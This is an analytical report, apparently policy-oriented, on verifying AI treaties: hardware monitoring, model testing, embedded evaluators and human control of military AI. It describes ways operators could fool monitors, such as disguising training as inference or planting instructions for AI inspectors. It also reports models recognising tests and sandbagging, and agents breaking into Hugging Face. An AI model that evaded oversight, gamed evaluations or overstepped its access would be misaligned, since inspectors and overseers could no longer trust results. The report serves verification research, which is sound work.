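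Checking that the records are complete is harder, because random sampling can't find a job that was never recorded. Inspectors could look for unrecorded work by filling a machine's whole memory with random data and then demanding pieces of it at short notice. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design's account of its own early experiments, estimates that wiping a system built around Nvidia's GB200 would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes if inspectors ignored its permanent storage. At two dollars per chip-hour, a full day's wipe of 100,000 chips would cost the operator $4.8 million in lost computing time, so inspectors would presumably wipe machines rarely, or only a few at a time.

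### Measuring the power supply

Sensors provide another way to check whether the records are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters and similar instruments to estimate how much work a data centre has done, then comparing the total with the declared jobs. The pattern of current a chip draws can also reveal what kind of work it is doing.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of job. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, which it never does during inference.

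Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Once they had given the software examples of some disguises, it detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four, even when the disguise used was not among those examples. It detected only 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest one, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so anyone cheating this way would need more chips or time.

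Chips also measure their own power use and temperature, and inspectors could read these figures without installing anything. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on nine types of chip and reported 98 per cent accuracy, which fell to 43 per cent against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The bigger problem is that the figures come from the operator's software, so the operator could forge them. An external probe belongs to the inspectors, so the operator would have to change the work itself to fool it.

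A different approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 GPU. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, though it was built without examples of training or of the five methods used to disguise it. It also detected all 188 episodes of training concealed within declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

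The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Kimpson used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors make the initial recording of permitted work, the system may learn to accept training and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would have to control the machine during that recording.

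Both teams used H200s hosted by Amodo Design, and neither showed that its method works across different types of chip. An operator would also have reason to hesitate because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, attackers have used physical signals of this kind to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A state might therefore insist on processing the readings in a sealed system, as with the network traffic.

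These sensors distinguish training from inference, so they could help enforce a limit on training. Their main drawback for an agreement about weapons is that answering a question about a virus and answering one about a recipe are both inference, and neither study tested whether the sensors could tell the two apart.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. By comparison, 128 agents each writing 50 words a second produce well under a megabyte of text a second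 in total.

Inspectors could therefore cap the outside connection at one megabyte a second. The connection could still carry all the text, but one full exchange of updates would take 23 days, and training normally needs many thousands of them. Inspectors would have to examine and guard the cables, but they would not need to see any code or data, and neither side would need to trust the other's chips. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

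The limit would suit a data centre declared for inference only, since it would also prevent lawful training. Developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which would make the limit less effective over time. A single group could also train by itself. At the rate assumed earlier for training, 128 chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. That is below MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 but far more than a laboratory would need to retrain an open-weight model on viral data.

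A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. It could control which other chips that chip connects to, or save snapshots of its memory for comparison with the declared job. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Both states would have to trust the secure processor, which could also contain a backdoor, though it is a smaller and simpler component.

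### Prototypes and preparation time

Companies have begun to build some of this. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot recomputation system that the firm is building on a rack of H200s, using network taps and the DiFR method, but gives no results. It also says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed in which outsiders try to defeat verification equipment.

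Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* shows that this work is at an early stage. It describes a planned 18-month project that will start with two servers of eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing wants to verify where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs. The institute will plan attacks on the verification equipment without showing Lucid Computing the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. This would be a better test than a company's own demonstration.

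Lucid Computing aims to estimate computing work from an H100's power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That might be useful on 16 chips, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error that always ran in the same direction could conceal the work of 10,000, enough to run all the undeclared agents in the earlier example. Lucid Computing calls scaling up "unsolved" and says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

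Lucid Computing also relays a progress review by Amodo Design, which found that the basic algorithms for recomputation had advanced well. Work to secure the recomputation servers, ensure that taps are installed correctly and guard the equipment was not on track, and attempts to defeat a recomputation system had not started. Both firms want more support for this research, so they have some reason to describe the gaps as urgent, but neither claims success, though that would also benefit them.

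Estimates of preparation time depend on what the equipment has to withstand. Harack and colleagues allow the five years mentioned earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists many engineering problems and concludes that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on these problems. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install within weeks or months, using mostly existing parts, but this is a design goal, not a forecast. For equipment that has to resist a rival government, five years seems the more realistic figure, and only if governments pay for the work.

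### The same computation for a vaccine or a weapon

Even a perfect system of this kind would establish only what the chips computed, not why. If a laboratory declares that it ran an approved protein-design model with certain inputs, inspectors can repeat the job and get the same protein. The laboratory would pass whether it wanted the protein for a vaccine or a weapon. A larger sample or better sensors would not help, because the laboratory has no need to falsify the register.

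Some rules avoid this problem. If a treaty allowed only approved models at declared sites, attestation or recomputation could show that a job used one. Inspectors could also check outputs against an agreed list of known toxins, but they would miss any new toxic protein that a laboratory might design.

Learning more about what the chips are used for requires a person or a machine to read the questions and answers. Cankaya suggests putting AI inspectors inside the sealed room to read a sample of the work and release a very short verdict. In one existing scheme, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use the company's models and shows staff only general summaries. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has chosen not to connect it to automatic enforcement. A prototype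 by Hausenloy and Li detects whether a chip is training or running a model, which is much simpler than determining whether a scientist is working on a weapon.

Cankaya gives no error rates for judging purpose and lists accuracy as an open research question. Even a very good classifier would mostly raise false alarms if violations were rare. One that caught 99 per cent of forbidden conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent ones would flag about three forbidden conversations and 3,900 innocent ones in the earlier sample of 3.9 million. The rate of false alarms would probably be higher at a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, because its lawful work resembles what the classifier is designed to detect.

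A government could also try to fool the classifier. It might split a forbidden project into questions that each look harmless, and a random sample would rarely contain enough of them to show the pattern. It might train its model to hide forbidden answers in ordinary-looking text. Or it could put instructions to the AI inspector in the material it reads. Cankaya's partial answer is that inspectors could recheck old records with better software, so a cheating government would have to fool future classifiers as well as present ones.

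An inspector would want that answer, but an army would fear that its records would reveal what its planners worry about. To allow later inspections, the army would have to keep these records readable for years, or be able to reproduce them, and let a rival's computers process some of them. The host could insist on approving every program brought into the room, but it might miss some of what a complicated classifier could reveal. For example, a program presented as a detector of biological weapons might return "unsure" whenever a file mentioned submarines.

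False alarms would make this worse. If the system flagged an innocent military job, the army could clear itself only by revealing more about the job. If the army refused, the other side would be left with an unexplained alarm about a weapons programme. With thousands of false alarms a month, an army would face this choice constantly, and a rival could use the alarms as an excuse to ask about whatever interested it.

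Negotiators might therefore exempt military data centres from checks that read users' questions and the AI's answers, and accept only limits on connections or measurements of power use there. Armed forces would accept this much more readily, and it could still expose a large training run. But a government that wanted AI help with a weapon could then get it in its military data centres, on chips it had fully declared.

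## Examining a closed model

Inspectors who had confirmed that a declared chip ran a declared model would still not know what that model could do. If the model is closed, only its owner can show them, and its owner may be the government they suspect. They would want to know four things:

- What can the model do?
- Is it the model that the state actually uses?
- Do other versions of it exist?
- What has the state used it for?

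A promise of "access to the model" could mean several arrangements, and each leaves some of these questions open.

| Form of access | What can it do? | Is it the model in use? | Do other versions exist? | What has it been used for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | Partly: a success proves an ability, a failure doesn't rule it out | Roughly, by comparing answers | No | No |
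| Weights and training records | Best, because inspectors can retrain a copy | Yes, if they can also check the machines in use | Only versions in the records | No, though the training data may hint at a purpose |
| Tests in a jointly controlled facility | As well as the agreed tests allow | Only with a separate check on the machines in use | No | No |
| Cryptographic proofs | Only a score on a chosen test | Yes, for each job the proof covers | No | No, only that a given job used the model |
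| Usage logs | Indirectly | Yes, for logged jobs | Only versions that appear in the logs | Yes, for logged use |

No form of access to a model reliably shows whether other versions exist, just as IAEA inspections of declared material in Iraq did not reveal the country's secret nuclear programme.

### What 3,000 clean answers establish

The easiest check is to send the model prompts through the kind of interface customers use, while the host keeps the weights. Suppose a treaty requires a model to refuse certain requests, and inspectors send it 3,000 representative prompts without getting a prohibited answer. As with recomputed jobs, if the model gave prohibited answers to 0.1 per cent of such prompts, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb,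 this upper limit is three divided by the number of prompts, so 30,000 prompts with no prohibited answers would lower it to 0.01 per cent.

Even at a rate just under 0.1 per cent, a million similar prompts could produce nearly 1,000 prohibited answers, and a weapons team might need only one. The limit also depends on markers judging the answers correctly. If they miss half of the prohibited ones, it doubles to 0.2 per cent.

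Choosing representative prompts is difficult. If one ordinary request in 100,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. Inspectors would therefore have to write the dangerous prompts themselves, guessing what a weapons scientist would ask, in which language and over how long a conversation. The results would apply only to the kinds of prompts they had thought of.

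A test result would also apply only to the configuration tested. The same weights can behave differently with other standing instructions, without a filter, or with access to files and laboratory software. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, who says that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". A model that answers typed questions safely may do more harm as an agent that can run code.

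Inspectors could not use the result to judge a copy that the army had retrained to stop refusing. The 3,000 answers would be genuine, but the limit of 0.1 per cent would apply only to the public version.

A model may also refuse a task that it is able to do. To measure its ability, inspectors would need the host to switch off refusals, and they would need time to find the instructions and tools that produce the model's best work. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may still miss a model's highest level of ability because they lack resources or access, or because nobody has yet discovered the right techniques.

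### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model responds to the inspectors' prompts as it would to any others, which recent evidence makes doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 times in 100.

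The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones, with Google's rising from 0.76 to 0.87. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. If the trend among closed models has continued, the models that inspectors would most want to test are also the best at recognising tests.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but there is some evidence that models do. Li and colleagues cite studies in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, whose rate of remarking on being tested rose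 from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model behaved as its developer intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was honest, but a treaty inspector who did the same would have no finding to report, and the host could say that it had cooperated fully.

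For example, suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of the 3,000 prompts as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 600 prompts measure its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If the model recognises all 3,000, the test sets no limit on how often it fails in ordinary use.

A government could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train models to do it and that models may also do it without anyone intending it. A treaty that banned models above a certain score would give governments a reason to try. If a model underperformed without its government's knowledge, the government would make a false declaration in good faith, and inspectors who later discovered the hidden ability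 would find it hard to tell this from cheating.

Inspectors could make their tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests from the host's records, if the host allowed it, but few of these requests would concern anything forbidden. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that testers have brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

### What the weights and training records add

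Inspectors who had the weights would depend less on whether the model complied with their requests. They could retrain a copy to stop refusing, then measure how well it performed and how much computing the retraining took. This would give them some idea of what a military copy could do, even if they never saw one. If a day on eight chips were enough to turn the public model into a useful weapons assistant, its refusals would offer little protection against misuse by its own government.

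Training records would show which data the developer used and which versions of the model it saved during training. These earlier versions matter because developers often use a model internally before releasing it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An army could likewise take an early version that the developer had not yet taught to refuse anything.

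The host would have to trust the inspectors not to copy the weights. The inspectors would also have to keep their test questions secret. If the host learned the questions, it could train the model to pass, and questions written by experts on pathogens might teach the host something about pathogens.

### A test site that neither side controls alone

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a sound test: the inspectors must have the right model, both sides' secrets must be safe, and the test must measure what it claims to measure. They think engineers have nearly solved the first two in theory. A test in a jointly controlled facility could work like this:

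1. The host and the inspectors approve the test program together.
2. The host loads its model, and the chips compute a hash of the weights and the program.
3. The inspectors load their questions, which stay encrypted until they are inside the sealed part of the machine.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release, such as a score.
5. The inspectors compare the hash with one from the machines where the state uses the model.

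Without the comparison in the last step, the host could submit a weaker model for testing and withhold the real one. The comparison relies on attestation by the chips in use, so backdoors could compromise it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's sealed mode worked on only one H100 at a time, but a model with a trillion weights needs 16. They expected the technology for matching models to need one to four more years of work.

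The building is also hypothetical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists, among the things that still need to be built, small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure. A simpler option would be for inspectors to watch the host's staff run the tests in the host's own laboratory. This could start sooner, but the inspectors might see too much of the host's work or too little to know which model was running.

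Flexible tests are harder to run when both sides have to approve the program in advance, because a good tester changes the questions after seeing the answers and may want to retrain the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI system to do the testing. The rivals would then have to agree that this system was competent and honest, which is much the same problem as judging the model being tested.

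### Proofs about a model

A hash can show only whether two models are identical, so a lightly corrected copy would look as unrelated to the original as a different model would. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often modify their models between outside testing and release. If inspectors required an exact match, many honest developers would fail.

A secure audit trail could help inspectors check whether the version in use came from the tested one through a small number of changes. The developer would record every change to the model in a log that nobody could rewrite unnoticed. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Retraining a model to remove its refusals may alter the weights far less than an ordinary update does, so inspectors would need to know the purpose of each change as well as its size.

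The host could use the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to show that the model with a published hash had given certain answers to the inspectors' questions, without the weights leaving its premises. If the computation needed grew in proportion to the model's size, then at the speed in the test that Cankaya cites, proving 3,000 answers from a trillion-weight model would occupy about 2,100 Nvidia A100 chips for a day, which a government could afford occasionally.

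A host could in principle use such a proof to show that its model scored 12 out of 100 on a particular test, because the score is the result of a computation. It could not prove that the model is unable to help design a pathogen, because that claim covers every question anyone might ask. It also could not prove that it has no other model, because it could leave a hidden model out of the proof.

### Hidden versions and usage logs

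To verify how a state uses a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and make sure each was monitored as agreed. Scher and Thiergart suggest never letting the weights leave a closely watched data centre. The limits on leaks described earlier would help, but inspectors would have to be there before training began, or the government could already have made a copy.

They also suggest that intelligence services look for signs that a state is using far more capable models than it has shown to inspectors. A very capable model might be detectable through its effects on the economy or the armed forces. They expect AI research and cyber operations to be hard to detect this way. Weapons design by a small team would probably be equally hard to detect.

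Usage logs are the most direct evidence of what people have asked a model to do. A company that runs a closed model for its customers can record each request, the account that sent it and the answer. Inspectors could search these records for questions about pathogens, then ask the company who was behind a suspicious account. They would see nothing from a copy of the model that ran with logging switched off. An army would also object to sharing its logs, as it would to any check that let inspectors read users' questions.

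### Reading a model's inner workings

Inspectors who cannot rely on testing might instead look for a dangerous ability in the model's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a model into components and explain them in terms people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this young field with the physical measurements used in earlier arms control, and they doubt that all AI experts would accept its results as conclusive. They also point out that states have not agreed on formal definitions of the abilities they would prohibit.

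Without such definitions, rival governments would have no standard for judging the evidence, whereas INF inspectors had neutron benchmarks that both sides had confirmed. Suppose inspectors found a model component that became active whenever someone asked how to alter a virus. American experts might call it evidence of weapons work, Chinese experts might say that vaccine research requires the same knowledge, and both could be right.

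Fujimoto and Benz argue a position and offer no experiment comparing how experts judge such evidence. Acceptance by all AI experts is also a stricter standard than arms control has usually met. The Soviets and Americans only needed to agree with each other on what a neutron reading meant. Inspectors could still use interpretability to decide where to look. For instance, some of the studies that Li and colleagues cite found internal signals of test recognition in open-weight models. Inspectors with access to the weights could treat such a signal as a reason to distrust a clean result.

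Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of a military system they would share for inspection, such as weights, code, training data and logs. They also propose research into limiting the computing power used for military AI, because inspectors can measure computing power. They suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. It may hold for a system that plans campaigns, but it looks doubtful for weapons design, because a trained model running on two servers can assist with that.

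### Evaluators inside American companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators avoid some of the weaknesses of outside testing because they can see unfinished models and talk to the people who build them.

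Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The six METR staff received computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

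Customer data would be the most useful category for a treaty on how states use AI, because it shows what people asked the models to do. Even the deepest access that an American company has announced excludes this data. Anthropic has good reason to protect its customers, and METR may not need to know who asked what to assess the risks of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from the assessors on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry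 it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the access to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes a rule that Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Such a rule would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a government under inspection could decline to confirm whatever embarrassed it. But Apollo Research may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain the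 limits of its work publicly as essential. Treaty inspectors should want the same right, because a list of what the host would not let them check is evidence.

The companies' main worry resembles that of governments. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

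For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several rival developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which private information it could make public. METR also assessed each company as a whole, on a schedule that did not depend on product releases. A treaty could schedule assessments the same way, because a state has no reason to announce the release of a military model.

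Even experienced evaluators can struggle with the volume of material. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Foreign inspectors on a short visit would face the same difficulty, and their host might also be trying to mislead them.

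### Chinese regulators and the use of either system abroad

Chinese regulators already have powers that no American evaluator has. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a company offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. He said regulators can also inspect the training data, the labels people have added to it, and the algorithms. The company can't refuse, whereas an American company could choose not to invite METR.

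The Chinese rules do not give outside evaluators an ongoing presence inside a company while it develops a model. A national framework mentions models that deceive their evaluators and recommends that developers check safety during training, but Zhao points out that it is only guidance. The binding duties apply only to services offered to the public, so they presumably would not cover a model that an army or a weapons laboratory built for its own use.

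As it stands, neither system would give a foreign government much assurance. If Chinese regulators reported that a Chinese model was safe, the United States would be relying on the government whose conduct was in question. China could read METR's reports on Anthropic, but Anthropic, an American company, chose METR, controls what it can see and can remove parts of its reports. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a public authority, and no bank admits examiners sent by a hostile power.

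The two governments could still build on these systems by writing a set of tests together, having each country's evaluators run them on its own companies' models, and letting a few observers from the other side watch in a jointly controlled facility. This would combine the compulsion in Chinese law with the closer access in American practice. It would give each government some evidence that the other was making a reasonable effort to police its companies, but would not show what either government's own laboratories and armed forces were doing. Each state would also fear losing secrets to an enemy, much as companies fear losing them to competitors.

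### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models avoid most of these access problems. A foreign government can download the model, test it in private with secret questions and retrain it as often as it likes, without asking the developer. Rival experts can repeat each other's tests on exactly the same weights, which rules out differences between models as a source of disagreement about the results.

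Hall explains that the owner of a closed model can restrict its use and change its safeguards as new risks appear, while people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has no log of requests to copies on other people's machines and can't recall those copies.

This concerns both the US and Chinese governments. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing a model's weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. If so, Chinese regulators might lack a firm legal basis for inspecting a model that laboratories worldwide could be running.

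Open models could also be useful to inspectors. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Inspectors examining evidence of weapons work might meet similar refusals. Two rival governments could also each examine an open model before letting it read their secret files, which neither could do with the other's closed model.

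If a government secretly retrained a foreign open-weight model, as in the earlier example of the hidden laboratory, no evaluator or regulator would have a reason to visit. Inspectors could download the same model and learn what a retrained copy might be able to do. But to learn whether the government had made such a copy, they would need to find the computers it used, persuade someone to talk, or notice what the government did with the model's answers.

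## Checking that people still make military decisions

A drone that fires only on its operator's command can look exactly like one that picks its own targets. The airframe, cameras and missiles may be identical, and only the control software differs. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making such a drone autonomous might take no more than flipping a software switch. Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone needed human approval to fire, its owner could install different software the next day. Command systems pose the same problem. A system that proposes targets to an officer could, with a change of settings, send them straight to a missile battery.

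States could avoid the problem by banning all armed drones, since inspectors can see a bomb bay or a missile mount. But Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up soon. A workable rule would therefore allow remotely controlled weapons but require people to make certain decisions. Gubrud and Altmann think a state would struggle to hide a large programme for developing and testing powerful autonomous weapons. That may help inspectors with new weapons, but it would help much less with updates to old ones.

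### Three duties and the evidence they would leave

Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policymakers need to classify the ways people can control AI weapons before they can write workable rules. Negotiators could choose from at least three duties.

| Duty | What it requires | Evidence it would leave | How AI could still make the real decision |
|---|---|---|---|
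| Nuclear use | An authorised person orders every launch of a nuclear weapon | Launch procedures and the design of the command system, both extremely secret | The person acts on a false warning that AI produced |
| Major operations | A named commander approves every operation above an agreed size before it starts | A signed and dated order, with staff papers | The order leaves the choice of targets to software |
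| Each attack | A person selects every target and orders the attack on it | A record of every command, perhaps thousands a month | The person approves whatever the software recommends |

In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors could not check this against a sample of past decisions, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They would have to study how the nuclear command system works, and no nuclear power is likely to show that to a rival.

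The duty on major operations is closest to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding. Negotiators would first have to define "major", for example as any operation with more than 1,000 troops or any strike on another state's territory. This duty would then be the easiest to document, because armies already write orders. It would also be the easiest to comply with in form only, because a general could sign one order for a month-long campaign and let software choose 5,000 targets.

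A duty covering each attack would restrict AI the most, but it is hard to word. If an officer sends 100 drones against an airfield, that might count as one attack or a hundred. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons for a similar gap. The directive relied on a human operator to "select" targets but left unclear whether the operator had to mark each one or could just say "go". Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people are too slow to respond, provided that a person supervises the system and it never targets people.

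Some military thinkers would have people exercise control in advance. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building a commander's intentions and limits into the AI instead of relying on a person to step in from time to time. The evidence of human control would then be a list of those limits and the name of the officer who set them. A state could sincerely consider this human control while a rival considered it a breach.

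### Sealed records of each command

Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, and expect armies to reject the attempt as too intrusive. They propose checking individual attacks afterwards instead. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want autonomous weapons banned. Their scheme works roughly like this:

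1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon won't work without these keys.
2. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order to fire.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
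5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times. The army keeps the records themselves.
6. If someone later questions an attack, the inspectors ask for the record and check that it still produces the same hash.

The order must come before the shot. If the weapon's box also holds the hash from the control station, the two were in contact at the time. Altmann would let inspectors choose attacks at random or because of something suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a person. They would wait until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, probably some months but not much more than a year. He expects the added cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

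The scheme protects secrets well. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database could use its list of times to learn when and how often an army used its remotely operated weapons, but this is much less than software inspections would reveal. Gubrud and Altmann's claim that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish" is therefore a little optimistic.

Drones that destroy themselves on impact are harder to check because the box on the weapon is destroyed too. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes, but the inspectors would then have no separate record from the weapon. Jamming could also make a lawful attack look autonomous. If a drone lost contact after receiving the order to fire, its box might never receive the matching hash.

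### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more hopeful about inspecting weapons in advance. He argues that inspectors do not need to see all of a weapon's software, only the part that controls the function in question. For a drone, the inspection could go as follows:

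1. Engineers divide the drone's systems into open zones, which inspectors may examine, and closed ones, which they may not. Inspectors assume that AI could be running anywhere in the closed zones.
2. The system that releases weapons goes in an open zone.
3. A short program called a checkpoint filters every instruction that enters this zone. It might accept target coordinates from a closed navigation system but reject an order to fire from the same source.
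4. Inspectors trace where an order to fire can come from. If it can come only from a source under human control, the drone passes.
5. They keep a hash of the open software and compare it with a new one at the next visit.

If inspectors hash the weapon-release system separately, the army could update the drone's navigation software every week without changing that hash. A hash of all the drone's software would change with each update, and inspectors would have to start again. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the systems in many existing weapons are too interconnected to separate like this, so the method would mostly suit new designs.

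Inspectors might trace an order to fire back to the drone's radio receiver, but software could have sent the order from the ground station, so they would have to inspect the ground station as well. Even if a person there has to approve each strike, an AI that supplies the coordinates is choosing the target, and the person decides only whether to fire.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips in the weapon as a simpler first check. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, goes further and regards the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run them autonomously. His caution seems justified, since Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

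The owner could change the weapon's software between inspections and restore the approved version before the next one. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes attaching a sensor to the weapon to measure its Van Eck radiation, the electromagnetic signals that electronics give off as they process code. The sensor would be trained to recognize the inspected software's normal signal patterns and would alert inspectors to unfamiliar ones. It would not need to read the code, and Mittelsteadt thinks the signals are too garbled to reveal a complex system's algorithms.

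### What researchers have tested

Mittelsteadt called his sensor "theoretical". His main evidence was a study, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, that used a nearly identical method to find malware and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. He concluded that inspectors could detect forbidden changes "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is too strong, because inspectors can't work out from a high detection rate how many false alarms to expect. He also noted that ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers affect the signals the sensor measures, and a combat drone may be subject to all three.

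The nearest recent tests are the 2026 experiments on data-centre chips, which used a probe on the power cable to distinguish training from inference. That distinction offers little help in checking whether people still make military decisions, because a drone that recognises targets runs inference whether or not a person approves the shot.

The sealed records have had even less testing. In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann wrote that the glass boxes still needed to be developed, the rules for self-destroying weapons worked out, and cheating studied systematically. No public trial on a weapon seems to have followed.

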